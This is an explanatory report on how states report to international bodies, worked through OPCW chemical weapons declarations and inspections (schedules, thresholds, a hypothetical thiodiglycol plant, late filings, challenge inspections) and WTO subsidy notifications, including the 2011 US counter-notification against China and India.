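# Treaty reporting requirements: how states report to international bodies, and how such duties could apply to frontier AI

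## What a treaty reporting duty is

A treaty reporting duty obliges a government to send an international body information about its own conduct or about what companies do on its territory. For example, a company that makes thiodiglycol, which is used in ballpoint-pen ink but can also be used to make mustard gas, calculates how many tonnes it has produced each year. A government office collects this figure, along with those of other firms, and sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, whose inspectors may later visit the plant. Similarly, a government that subsidises its shipyards reports the programme's purpose, cost and duration to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Geneva. The WTO does not inspect the shipyards, but every other member government can read the report and ask questions about it.

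Not every treaty contains a reporting duty. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) covers a random sample of nearly 200 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. Some had no provisions for monitoring what the parties do, some had very basic ones, and a few had elaborate systems.

The chemical plant's figures are part of a declaration, a state's formal report of its own facilities, materials or activities under an arms control treaty. The shipyard document is a notification, a formal report of a law, subsidy or measure to the World Trade Organization (WTO). "Notification" can also mean a report of an event, such as an accident, to another international body. In both cases the report goes to a secretariat, the international body's permanent staff, who process what governments send.

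Verification means testing a report against independent evidence such as inspections, trade data or satellite images. It checks whether what the state reported is true (correctness) and whether the state reported everything it had to (completeness). Suppose a government declares one plant and 40 tonnes. An inspector can check the 40 tonnes by visiting the plant and comparing the declaration with the tanks and the ledgers. Completeness is harder to check because the declaration doesn't show where to look for an undeclared second plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, encountered this problem in Iraq. Antonia Chayes (2006) writes in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* that the agency's credibility suffered when it emerged that Iraq had eluded its inspections before 1991, and that even its later, stronger rules only partly addressed the problem of finding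 undeclared activities.

Transparency is broader than reporting. Foreign Policy's *End of Secrecy* (1998) defined it as the opposite of secrecy, whereas a reporting duty usually comes with limits on who may read the report. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on protecting confidential information, which has the same legal force as the main text, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. A state can therefore report a firm's production figures to the secretariat without revealing them to the firm's competitors. WTO subsidy notifications, by contrast, are public.

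### The OPCW and the WTO

The organisation in The Hague is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention entered into force in 1997 and had 193 member states by 2024, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements. The members elect a 41-seat Executive Council, and a Director-General runs daily operations. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so, and they must destroy any weapons and weapons factories they have. As the U.S. government explains it, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The tonnages from an ink-ingredient plant matter partly because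 inspectors can measure quantities but cannot observe intentions.

The WTO opened in Geneva in 1995 as the successor to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a 1947 treaty, and has more than 160 members. Its agreements regulate tariffs, product standards, trade in services and intellectual property, among other things. They leave most subsidies lawful, but members may not pay a subsidy on condition that the recipient exports or buys domestic goods instead of imports. Members can challenge other subsidies to particular firms or industries if their interests are harmed, and the member granting these subsidies must notify the WTO of them even if no one objects. The WTO also reviews each member's trade policy as a whole. *Information gaps, information systems and the WTO's trade policy review mechanism* (Ghosh, 2008) dates the review procedure to 1989, before the WTO existed.

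So most of the activity that governments report to either body is lawful. Filing a declaration or notification does not admit wrongdoing, and governments would presumably file far fewer if it did.

### From trigger to consequence

Ghosh uses the term "information system" for the institutions, actors and procedures that collect, analyse and pass on information about what a treaty's members do. For a reporting duty, such a system has six steps.

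| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | WTO subsidy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Holding chemical weapons, or handling listed chemicals above a set quantity | Granting a subsidy to particular firms or industries |
| Collection at home | The National Authority, a designated government office, gathers figures from companies and agencies | A ministry gathers details from the departments and regional governments that pay |
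| Submission | To the OPCW's secretariat | To the WTO's secretariat, for circulation to all members |
| Review | Secretariat staff study the declaration, and inspectors visit some of the sites | Other members study the notification and question it in a committee |
| Follow-up | Requests for clarification, amended declarations, further inspections | Written answers, or a report by one member of what another left out |
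| Consequence | Members can suspend a state's rights and take grave cases to the United Nations | Another member can bring a dispute over the subsidy itself |

A trigger needs a rule about whose activities count, which can be hard to write. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent when a company it partly owns develops the agent in another country. According to the U.S. government, they avoided the problem by applying "jurisdiction" and "control" to places instead of objects. A state is responsible for what it owns or possesses, and for everything in places under its legal or physical control, regardless of who owns it.

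Collection is mostly a domestic matter. Companies hold the tonnage figures, so a state usually needs a national law requiring them to report those figures to the government. A government can also narrow its own duty at this stage. When the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Senator Jesse Helms insisted on 28 conditions, one of which reduced the types of industry that had to make declarations. Chayes argues that the conditions gave other states an opening to do the same.

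Review differs most from treaty to treaty. Koremenos and Raustiala borrow two terms from research on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In a "police patrol", a central authority regularly looks for violations, as IAEA inspectors do. A "fire alarm" relies on outsiders, usually those with a stake in the matter, to raise a complaint. The WTO relies mainly on fire alarms. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, points out that WTO rules have force only when a state files a formal complaint. The WTO's trade policy reviews add an element of patrol.

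Dai explains the difference by asking who suffers from a breach, whether the victims can easily detect it, and whether their own government cares about them. An exporter that loses sales to a subsidised rival has a strong reason to notice and can complain to its trade ministry. A hidden stockpile of nerve agent has no victims until someone uses it, so inspectors have to look for it. Reformers often propose copying the inspections of the nuclear or chemical treaties into other fields, but she thinks these inspections will not last unless governments in the new field have similar incentives to support them.

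Consequences tend to be weak. The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It informs its members and the UN Security Council, and they decide what to do. The OPCW's members did suspend some of Syria's rights, but Dai notes that most human rights treaty bodies rarely do more than collect governments' reports on themselves. Even that may help. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, point to recent research that associates reporting to human rights bodies with better practice at home. Reporting may not be the cause, since governments that already intend to improve may also be more willing to report.

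### What reporting is for

Scholars commonly say that reporting helps governments coordinate, reassures those that comply, and deters those that might not. *The New Sovereignty* (1995), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, is a standard work on the subject, with chapters on transparency, reporting and verification.

Coordination problems are the easiest of the three, because governments have no wish to cheat one another and only need to know what the others are planning. If a country changes its safety standard for toys, foreign manufacturers need to see the new text before they ship the next batch, and the country gains little by hiding it. Dai, following the political scientist Duncan Snidal, notes that treaties for such problems need information only about what the parties want, not about whether each is keeping its word. Shared information can still greatly help governments that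 have few staff to gather it themselves. Ghosh calls lack of information a severe barrier to developing countries' effective participation in the trade system.

Reassurance matters when states can gain by cheating. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the others do, but all end up worse off if all cheat. A government may be willing to give up a weapon if its rivals do too, but it needs some way of knowing that they have. Robert Keohane, whose work Koremenos and Raustiala summarise, compared the problem to the market for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one may stay away, which also hurts honest sellers. States that cannot observe one another's conduct may likewise pass up agreements that would benefit them all. Chayes recalls that during the Cold War the superpowers opened the roofs of missile silos when a satellite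 passed over, to help confirm that the declared missiles were still inside.

Deterrence works through the fear of exposure, but scholars disagree about how much reporting and verification contribute to it. Chayes thinks that in the Cold War the weapons themselves deterred cheating far more than verification did. She also thinks the deterrent effect has since shrunk, because sanctions can be evaded and terrorists do not respond to threats, while reassurance "may still hold some promise". By contrast, Dai cites work by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom on the US-Soviet arms treaties. Those treaties had no formal enforcement provisions, yet the expectation that a dramatic violation would be punished still helped to keep both sides compliant. The two views can be reconciled, because the likely response of the injured party is what deters cheating, and reporting and verification supply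 the information that triggers that response. Where no response is likely, a reporting duty probably deters very little.

In *On Compliance*, an introductory chapter to a larger study, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments break treaties on purpose less often than for other reasons. They concede that nobody can prove that states mostly keep their treaties, but they consider the rival claim, that states keep them only when it suits them, equally untestable. They adopt the first claim as an assumption because they think it is more useful to anyone trying to improve compliance. If they are right, reports are useful for more than deterring deliberate violations, because they also show the secretariat which governments have misread a rule or lack the staff to apply it.

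### Reports from governments that may lie

A government with a secret weapons programme will not declare it. Koremenos and Raustiala write that self-reports let a state show that it means to comply, but that fears of inaccurate reporting limit their value. The Biological Weapons Convention supports this concern. It has no formal inspection process and relies on voluntary exchanges of information, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Wasil and colleagues see this as an example of a lack of verification and an over-reliance on self-reporting.

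Even so, a false report is more useful to other governments than no report, because later evidence can contradict it. Once a state has declared one plant and 40 tonnes, others can compare that claim with customs records, satellite photographs or a former employee's account. Without the declaration, a photograph might show a building with pipes, but there would be no claim to check it against. Such evidence is also easy to misread, either as a sign of a violation or as a sign of compliance. Chayes gives the examples of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed under President Clinton, and of trucks in Iraq that American officials mistook for mobile weapons laboratories. A declaration that describes a plant and its products gives an honest government some protection against such errors. The declaration has to be specific, because a photograph can't contradict a general assurance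 that a state respects its obligations.

A false report is easier to detect when there is other information to check it against. Ronald Mitchell's 1998 article *Sources of Transparency*, as Koremenos and Raustiala summarise it, distinguishes a state's reports on itself, reports about it by others, and reports on the underlying problem, such as how it changes in response to what states do. If every party reports lower emissions of a gas while its concentration in the air keeps rising faster than before, at least one report is probably wrong, even if nobody yet knows which. Mitchell also stressed that some behaviour is much easier to conceal than other behaviour. A ship can dump waste at sea unobserved, but a ballistic missile test is obvious, so a lie about the test would be exposed quickly.

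A reporting duty also makes an omission a breach in itself. Owning a thiodiglycol plant is lawful, and it would be very hard to prove that the owner means to make mustard gas. But showing that the plant exists, produces more than the reporting threshold and is missing from the declaration is much easier, and is enough to establish a violation. For example, Wasil and colleagues recount that the IAEA inspected Iran after an opposition group exposed hidden nuclear work there in 2002, and found it in breach of its obligations. The findings rested largely on material and activities that Iran had failed to report, and the IAEA did not have to prove that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

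All of this depends on the reports being mandatory. A state that leaves a laboratory out of its exchanges under the Biological Weapons Convention may arouse suspicion, but the gap alone does not put it in breach of the treaty. Under a binding duty, a ministry has failed to report whether it lost a form or hid a factory, so a secretariat that finds a gap has good reason to ask for a correction before anyone makes an accusation.

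## How chemical plants and stockpiles are declared to the OPCW

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes two kinds of declaration. Under Article III it declares weapons, the factories that made them, and the tear gas and similar agents that its police hold. Under Article VI it declares chemical work that the treaty permits, most of it in private industry. Both initial declarations are due 30 days after the Convention enters into force for that state. The weapons declaration is mainly an inventory of what the state must then destroy, whereas the industrial declaration recurs every year.

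### Weapons and riot control agents

Under the treaty's Verification Annex, a state must declare the coordinates of each chemical weapons storage site, a diagram showing the bunkers, the number of munitions of each type and calibre, and the nominal weight of chemical in each. It must also declare weapons it has sent abroad or received since 1 January 1946, if they exceeded 1 tonne of a chemical in a year, and submit a plan for destroying what it still holds. Inspectors visit the storage sites promptly after the declaration arrives. They count the munitions, identify the chemicals and attach seals that would show whether anyone had removed stock during the count.

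WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student model of the United Nations, puts declared stockpiles at 72,304 tonnes. The OPCW verified the destruction of the last of them in July 2023, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). States still have declarations to make under Article III, partly because Syria's declaration proved incomplete and partly because old munitions are still being found. Japan abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China, and by the end of January 2026 the secretariat had verified the destruction of 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Britain must declare each new find on its own soil within 180 days, as the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*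 explains.

The rules for riot control agents are much lighter. A state must name each chemical it holds for this purpose, but it doesn't have to declare the quantity or accept regular inspections of its holdings. The Director-General told members in 2025 that his staff therefore could not verify that states used these agents only for policing. In 2014, the OPCW's scientific advisers reviewed 59 chemicals from states' declarations and concluded that only 17 met the treaty's definition of a riot control agent.

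### The schedules and their thresholds

For industry, the treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules by the danger they pose and how much commerce depends on them. Schedule 1 contains the nerve agents, mustard gas and a few close precursors, which have almost no peaceful use. A state may hold at most 1 tonne of them in total, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. Schedule 2 contains chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, once served as weapons or can help to make them, but industry uses them in large quantities.

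A fourth category covers "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that appear on none of the lists. Their products are mostly harmless, but some of their equipment could also make weapons. The rules are stricter for products containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine because these elements occur in many chemical warfare agents. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

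The Verification Annex sets two thresholds for most of these categories, one for declaration and a higher one for routine inspection.

| Category | Declaration required above, per year | Routine inspection possible above, per year | Past activities due | Anticipated activities due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, except in laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine | Every declared facility | 90 days after the year ends | 90 days before the year begins |
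| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg | 90 days after | 60 days before |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 90 days after | 60 days before |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 90 days after | 60 days before |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 90 days after | 60 days before |
| Other chemical production facilities | 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine at a single plant | 200 tonnes | 90 days after | None |

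The activities that count also vary by schedule. For Schedule 2, a plant has to add up what it produces, processes and consumes, so a factory that only buys thiodiglycol and turns it into something else may have to declare. For Schedule 3 and the unlisted chemicals, only production counts towards the plant-site thresholds. When a Schedule 1 chemical is traded between countries, both governments also normally notify the OPCW 30 days before it crosses a border.

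A company may need a chemist to work out whether its product is on a list, because many entries describe a family of related molecules instead of a single substance. The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. In 2019 members added three families and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, the first amendment to the lists since the Convention entered into force.

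### A 5-tonne plant from ledger to inspection

Suppose a company called Merrow makes 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells it to ink manufacturers. Merrow reports because a national law requires it to, and Article VII of the Convention obliges every member to pass such a law. According to the OPCW, 131 of the 193 members had comprehensive legislation by November 2025, and the other 62 had only partial measures or none. In some of those 62 countries, a company like Merrow might be free to ignore its government's questionnaire.

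The law requires Merrow, a chemical company, to report to its government. Early each year, Merrow adds up its batch records and sends a return that identifies the site, its owner and the plant within the site that makes the declared chemical. The return also gives the plant's capacity, the tonnage made in the previous year, and how much of that Merrow used itself, sold at home or exported, and to which countries. In the autumn, Merrow sends a second return with its production plans for the following year.

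Both returns go to the National Authority, which combines Merrow's figures with those of other firms and may query anything that looks odd. The explanatory statement for India's proposed implementing law, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, gave this office the task of checking declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness. This is the only domestic check before the figures go to the OPCW, and its quality presumably depends on how many staff the office has and whether they know the industry.

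The National Authority then enters the data in the OPCW's electronic declaration system, EDIS, and can send the file over an encrypted channel. It can also still submit the declaration on paper. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), in its 2022 revision, calls for single-sided sheets with wide margins and forbids red paper, because staff scan the pages. If a state sends both versions and they differ, the paper version prevails.

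The secretariat's Declarations Branch in The Hague records the submission and asks the National Authority to clarify anything missing or inconsistent. Merrow's site is now declared, but it isn't in the pool from which the secretariat selects sites for routine inspection, because five tonnes is above the 1-tonne declaration threshold for a Schedule 2 precursor and below the 10-tonne inspection threshold. As long as the amount stays between those thresholds, Merrow's government must declare the figure each year, but inspectors won't routinely check it.

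Suppose Merrow wins a large order and plans to make 12 tonnes in 2027. Its government declares the plan by 1 November 2026, and the site enters the pool. If the order came after that date, the government would have to declare the extra production at least five days before it began. The test for inspection also covers the previous three calendar years, so a company can't escape inspection by making a large batch in one year and waiting for the next. If Merrow makes the 12 tonnes in 2027, the site stays in the pool until the end of 2030, even if production falls back to 5 tonnes in 2028.

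In mid-2028 the secretariat selects the site. It must give the government at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the plant, and the inspection may last up to 96 hours. The inspectors compare the declared tonnage with the ledgers, the stocks and the plant's capacity. They look for signs that anyone has diverted the thiodiglycol and check in particular that the site is not making any Schedule 1 chemical. Most visits rely on records and observation. The secretariat planned chemical sampling and analysis for only six of its 200 industry inspections in 2025.

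The inspectors find that Merrow made 13 tonnes in 2027, and that its government declared only 12 because a clerk left out a batch from December. They put their preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. The National Authority then sends the OPCW a corrected declaration. Under the handbook's rules, the National Authority must replace the whole page, and if the new text no longer fits on page 45, the replacement pages are numbered 45/a and 45/b. If nobody had been able to explain the extra tonne, the Director-General would have had to ask the government for clarification, and to inform the Executive Council if the doubt remained.

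Inspections of Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities are shorter and easier to prepare for, with 120 hours' notice and a normal limit of 24 hours. The Verification Annex caps the number a country must accept each year at three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared in these two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight inspections a year, while countries with 400 or 2,000 sites can each receive up to 20. The cap limits the burden on large producers, but it also makes a site in a country with a very large chemical industry less likely to be inspected in any given year.

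### Mixtures and national totals

Scheduled chemicals often leave the factory diluted in other products, and a rule that covered every trace would apply to many ordinary businesses. The Verification Annex exempts mixtures with a low concentration unless the chemical is easy enough to recover, and present in large enough amounts, to pose a risk. The members set the percentages in guidelines. A mixture containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 precursor or a Schedule 3 chemical needs no declaration. For the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, the limit is 1 per cent, or 10 per cent if the yearly quantity is below the inspection threshold.

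A Merrow customer that buys 20 tonnes of a 25 per cent thiodiglycol solution therefore handles 5 tonnes of the chemical without having to declare its plant. The customer would have to declare the plant if the solution were 35 per cent. This exemption does not apply to weapons, and in an Article III declaration the state must identify every chemical in a mixture and its percentage, and put the whole mixture in the category of its most toxic component.

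Besides declaring individual sites, a state sends aggregate national data, which are totals for the whole country. For each Schedule 2 chemical, it reports how much the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year, and it breaks the trade figures down by partner country. For Schedule 3, it reports production, imports and exports. Countries with no plant to declare can still have totals to report. For 2024, for example, the Seychelles filed only its national data on Schedule 3 chemicals. The breakdown by country lets the secretariat compare an exporter's figure with the importer's.

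### Confidentiality

Merrow's competitors would like to know its capacity, customers and production plans, so the government can mark these details as confidential when it submits them. The three levels of classification, from "restricted" to "highly protected", determine who in the secretariat may see the data and how staff must store and move it. Confidential material must reach the OPCW through an official representative or the encrypted channel, and only unclassified documents may go by ordinary post or email.

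Other governments also need some assurance that their neighbours comply, so they can ask the secretariat for the list of declared plant sites and for part of the information about each. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the policy as letting a state disclose enough to demonstrate compliance while protecting sensitive information. The commission is a standing body that can settle disputes over leaks. During inspections, a company can protect trade secrets unrelated to the treaty, as long as the inspectors can still do their work.

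How well this protects the data depends partly on computer security. According to the OPCW, the secretariat blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails between the Executive Council's sessions of October 2025 and March 2026. The Director-General warned that the most advanced attacks could give outsiders access to confidential information if they succeeded. A firm that doubts the secretariat's security has a reason to tell its government as little as the law allows.

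### How many states declare, and how late

The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reports that 66 states had declared their 2025 activities by the deadline of 31 March 2026. Six more had sent a nil declaration, which states that there is nothing to declare. A year earlier, 69 states had declared activities on time and seven had sent nil declarations.

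Another 21 states declared their activities for 2024 late, bringing the total to 90 by the end of March 2026. Close to a quarter of the 90 had therefore missed the deadline. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia were one day late, and six of the 21 filed within a week of the deadline, but 11 took more than a month. Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. The OPCW asks states that foresee a delay to warn it in advance, but only Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore had done so for the 2026 deadline.

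States are more punctual in declaring their plans. Only Belgium and Türkiye were late in declaring what their Schedule 2 and 3 sites expected to do in 2026, and neither by more than four days. However, far fewer states have to file these declarations. Thirty-seven declared plans and four sent nil declarations. Many of the 37 have large chemical industries and presumably well-staffed National Authorities. Twenty-four states, some of them among the 37, declared planned production at Schedule 1 facilities.

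In the figures for 2024, 90 of the 193 members had declared activities, 11 had sent nil declarations, and 92 had done neither. Most of the 92 probably had nothing above the thresholds. States without declarable activities generally don't have to report that, so an outsider can't distinguish a country with no relevant industry from one whose government never asked its companies. This matters most in countries that also lack a full implementing law.

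States have declared thousands of industrial sites worldwide, most of them in the category "other chemical production facilities." If a state files its declaration late, the secretariat may have to use the previous year's information to decide which sites to inspect.

### The number of inspections

The secretariat carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2025, in 39 countries. Of these, 130 were at other chemical production facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 facilities and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. It also carried out 200 in 2024, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office.

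In 2014, members set a higher target of 241 inspections a year, but the secretariat cut the number during the COVID-19 pandemic. The plan was to raise it to 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, from November 2025, welcomed the return to 241 and described it as already settled in the budget.

By 10 March 2026 the OPCW's secretariat had completed 45 of the 210 inspections planned for the year, slightly ahead of an even pace. But the Director-General warned that day that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the secretariat from carrying out the full plan. By November, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, had told members that about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget,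 remained unpaid. She had also asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027.

Much of the shortfall came from the United States. By October it had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution, according to the weapons expert Greg Koblentz, cited in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve.

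The plan for 2027 is still 241 inspections. The Executive Council unanimously supported a revised budget for that year, and the British delegation again welcomed the return to that number, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. But the secretariat will struggle to pay for inspectors' flights and salaries if its largest contributor pays late again.

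### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only sites that governments have declared. Under Article IX of the Convention, any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, to resolve a suspicion of non-compliance. The secretariat cannot initiate a challenge inspection itself. In Koremenos and Raustiala's terms, routine inspections are police patrols and challenge inspections are fire alarms.

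The accused state has no right to refuse the inspection. The Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Otherwise, the host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The host must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them inside within 108 hours of that arrival. It can cover equipment, log off computers and limit which rooms they enter, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer their concern by other means. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

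No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention entered into force in 1997. One reason may be that governments try quieter methods first. In its report on compliance with the Convention, the US government (2019) described diplomatic outreach as the first way to resolve a concern, and a challenge inspection as an escalation that remained available. Requesting an inspection also carries risks. The requesting government may have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used the 108 hours to clean up, that state can claim that they have cleared it. The threat alone may have discouraged some violations, but nobody can tell how many.

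Article IX also lets states formally request clarification, a milder step that they do use. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked the Executive Council to obtain answers from Sudan about alleged chemical weapons use in its civil war. Sudan replied, and the governments began a dialogue under the Council's supervision. In November 2026 Britain was still calling on Sudan to complete a national investigation and give its findings to the OPCW.

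## How WTO members notify subsidies and question one another

The WTO has no inspectors, so other governments do most of the checking of subsidy notifications. The rules are in the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the Subsidies Agreement), part of the WTO's *Multilateral Agreements on Trade in Goods*.

### Which subsidies a member must notify

The Subsidies Agreement sets no minimum size for reporting, unlike the rules for chemical plants. A member must notify any measure that is a financial contribution, confers a benefit, and is specific to certain firms or industries.

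Grants, loans and purchases of shares are financial contributions. So are loan guarantees, even if the government never has to pay out, and taxes that it would normally collect but waives. Supplying goods or services, such as cheap steel for a shipyard, can also count, but providing general infrastructure, such as a public road, does not. Directing a private bank to make the payments doesn't exempt a government from the duty to notify.

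The contribution must also leave the recipient better off. The WTO (2026) explains benefit in its training programme for officials as a comparison with the market. If a state bank lends a shipyard €100 million at 2 per cent when a commercial bank would charge 6 per cent, the benefit is about €4 million a year. If the state bank also charged 6 per cent, there would be no subsidy to notify.

A loan scheme open only to shipyards is specific, but a tax break that every firm with fewer than 50 employees receives automatically is not, because its criterion is neutral and applies across the economy. Under Article 2 of the agreement, a scheme that looks general on paper may still be specific if only a few firms use it, if some firms get disproportionately large amounts, or if officials use their discretion to favour certain firms. Subsidies for firms in a particular region are usually specific too,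 and so is any subsidy that depends on exporting or on buying domestic goods.

These tests leave more room for honest disagreement than a tonnage figure does. Two accountants may disagree about what a commercial bank would charge a loss-making shipyard, and therefore about whether the state's loan is a subsidy. A member that does not notify the loan may be hiding it, or may sincerely believe that it lent on market terms. Article 25 lets other members demand to know why a government considered a measure exempt from notification.

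### What a notification contains

Under Article 25, a notification must describe the subsidy's form, purpose and duration. It must give the amount per unit of product or, where that is impossible, the total or the annual budget. It must also include statistics that let other members assess the effects on trade. A government that leaves out any of these points must explain why.

Members have turned this list into a standard form with ten questions. *Methodological Paper for the WTO New and Full Subsidy Notifications Database*, by the WTO data analysts Mong and Xiang, reports that governments reworded some questions, merged others and skipped some in their 2021 notifications. Norway usually leaves out the programme's title, for example, and China put whole programmes into single rows of a table. Most of this is harmless, but the analysts had to match questions to answers by hand to put them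 all in a single spreadsheet. They also warn against counting each row as a separate programme, because the years covered vary and the same programme sometimes appears twice under slightly different names.

The form's requirements are loosest for trade effects. The government filing it decides what kind of statistics to provide and how much they cover, although trade effects are what a competitor's trade ministry most needs to know about.

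Article 25 sets a deadline of 30 June each year. Members were originally meant to file a full notification every third year and shorter updates in between, but in practice they now file full notifications every second year. The latest were due on 30 June 2025 and the next are due on 30 June 2027. The WTO also sends each member a yearly list of the notifications it owes, according to *WTO Notification Requirements*, training slides from CAREC, a Central Asian economic cooperation programme.

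A member that believes it has no notifiable subsidies must say so in writing, in a "nil notification". This is stricter than the OPCW's practice, because a government that stays silent breaks the WTO's rules even if it has nothing to report.

Article 25 also provides that notifying a measure does not prejudge its legal status, which matters most for subsidies that the agreement bans. But other members can still use the facts in the notification. A member whose industry suffers can bring a dispute or impose a countervailing duty, an extra import tariff that offsets the subsidy. The United States had 186 countervailing duty orders in force in January 2025, according to the *Subsidies Enforcement Annual Report to the Congress* (2025) from the Office of the United States Trade Representative and the Department of Commerce. A detailed notification could save investigators in such a case a good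 deal of work, which is one reason a government might prefer to file a vague one.

### Questions, replies and more questions

Every member sits on the Committee on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, which reviews the notifications. Members usually send questions in writing before a meeting, the notifying government replies in writing, and the committee discusses whatever remains unclear. A notification can stay on the agenda for several meetings. In October 2026 the committee was still reviewing one that Russia had filed for 2019.

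The WTO's *Convening Notice* (2024), which contains the agenda for a meeting on 29 October 2024, shows how these exchanges build up. China's 2023 notification had led to 11 further documents. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia had each sent questions, and China had replied to all four. Britain and the United States then sent follow-up questions. China had answered Britain's, but the agenda listed no reply to those from the United States.

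Few notifications get this much attention. Eleven members had notifications up for a first review at that meeting, and only Australia's and Nepal's had drawn written questions. Australia and Britain had asked most of the questions on the whole agenda. Australia had questioned at least 13 members, including Mauritius, Montenegro and Vanuatu. If those two delegations lost interest or staff, many notifications would probably go through without any written questions.

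Some members file too late for questions to be of much use. The Democratic Republic of the Congo submitted one document for ten notification cycles, from 2005 to 2023, and Kenya submitted one for 16. An exporter that lost sales to a subsidised competitor in 2006 could hardly have acted on the information by the time it was filed.

Article 25 requires members to answer questions "as quickly as possible and in a comprehensive manner", but it sets no deadline. A member that gets no answer, or an inadequate one, can raise the matter in the committee and ask again there. In May 2026 the United States complained that many written questions in WTO committees had gone unanswered for years, according to Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting* (2026). Another member replied that the United States and the EU had also failed to answer some questions.

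Members notify farm subsidies to a separate committee, which has similar difficulties despite a searchable online system for questions and replies. Members asked one another 191 questions for its November 2026 meeting, according to the WTO's *Members review trade trends for farm products, agricultural policies, discuss food security* (2026). By one member's count, almost a third of the questions from the previous meeting were still unanswered. The secretariat publishes a list of unanswered questions, so there is at least a public record when a government fails to reply.

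### The counter-notification of 2011

Questions about a notification are of little use if it omits the subsidy. Article 25.10 therefore lets a member that believes another has failed to notify a subsidy raise the measure with that government. If the government does not then notify it promptly, the member can itself bring the measure to the committee, which is called a counter-notification.

China joined the WTO in December 2001. In its first ten years it notified its subsidies once, in 2006, and covered only 2001 to 2004. India filed its first notification in nearly ten years in 2011 and listed three programmes. On 6 October 2011 the United States submitted its own lists of nearly 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones. The US trade representative, Ron Kirk, called the situation "simply intolerable" in USTR's *United States Details China and India Subsidy Programs in Submission to WTO*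 (2011).

Most of the evidence came from work that American officials had done for other purposes. They had found the Indian programmes in countervailing duty investigations. For China, they also drew on three earlier WTO disputes and an investigation of Chinese green technology policy that had begun in October 2010. Few other governments could have compiled such a list, because few run so many investigations.

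The WTO document *Request from the United States to China* (2011) identifies Chinese measures by title, issuing body and date. It includes more than 100 measures by provinces, cities and counties, 83 of them under a single central initiative to promote "famous export brands". The United States argued that if one initiative had produced so many local subsidies, there were probably many unreported ones.

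However, the list could not replace a notification from China, because a title and a date show that a measure exists but not how much money it paid out or to whom. Some entries were broad, such as the national income tax law for enterprises and a five-year plan for renewable energy, and the United States said only that the measures "appear" to provide specific subsidies. American officials also left out programmes for individual companies because their information about them was commercially confidential.

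Many of the measures had already ended. China had repealed the export-brand measures or let them lapse after the United States, Mexico and Guatemala began disputes over them in 2008. It had also scrapped a fund for wind power equipment in 2011 after another American case. The United States was asking China to report subsidies that disputes had already exposed, although in theory notifications come first and alert members to subsidies they may want to dispute.

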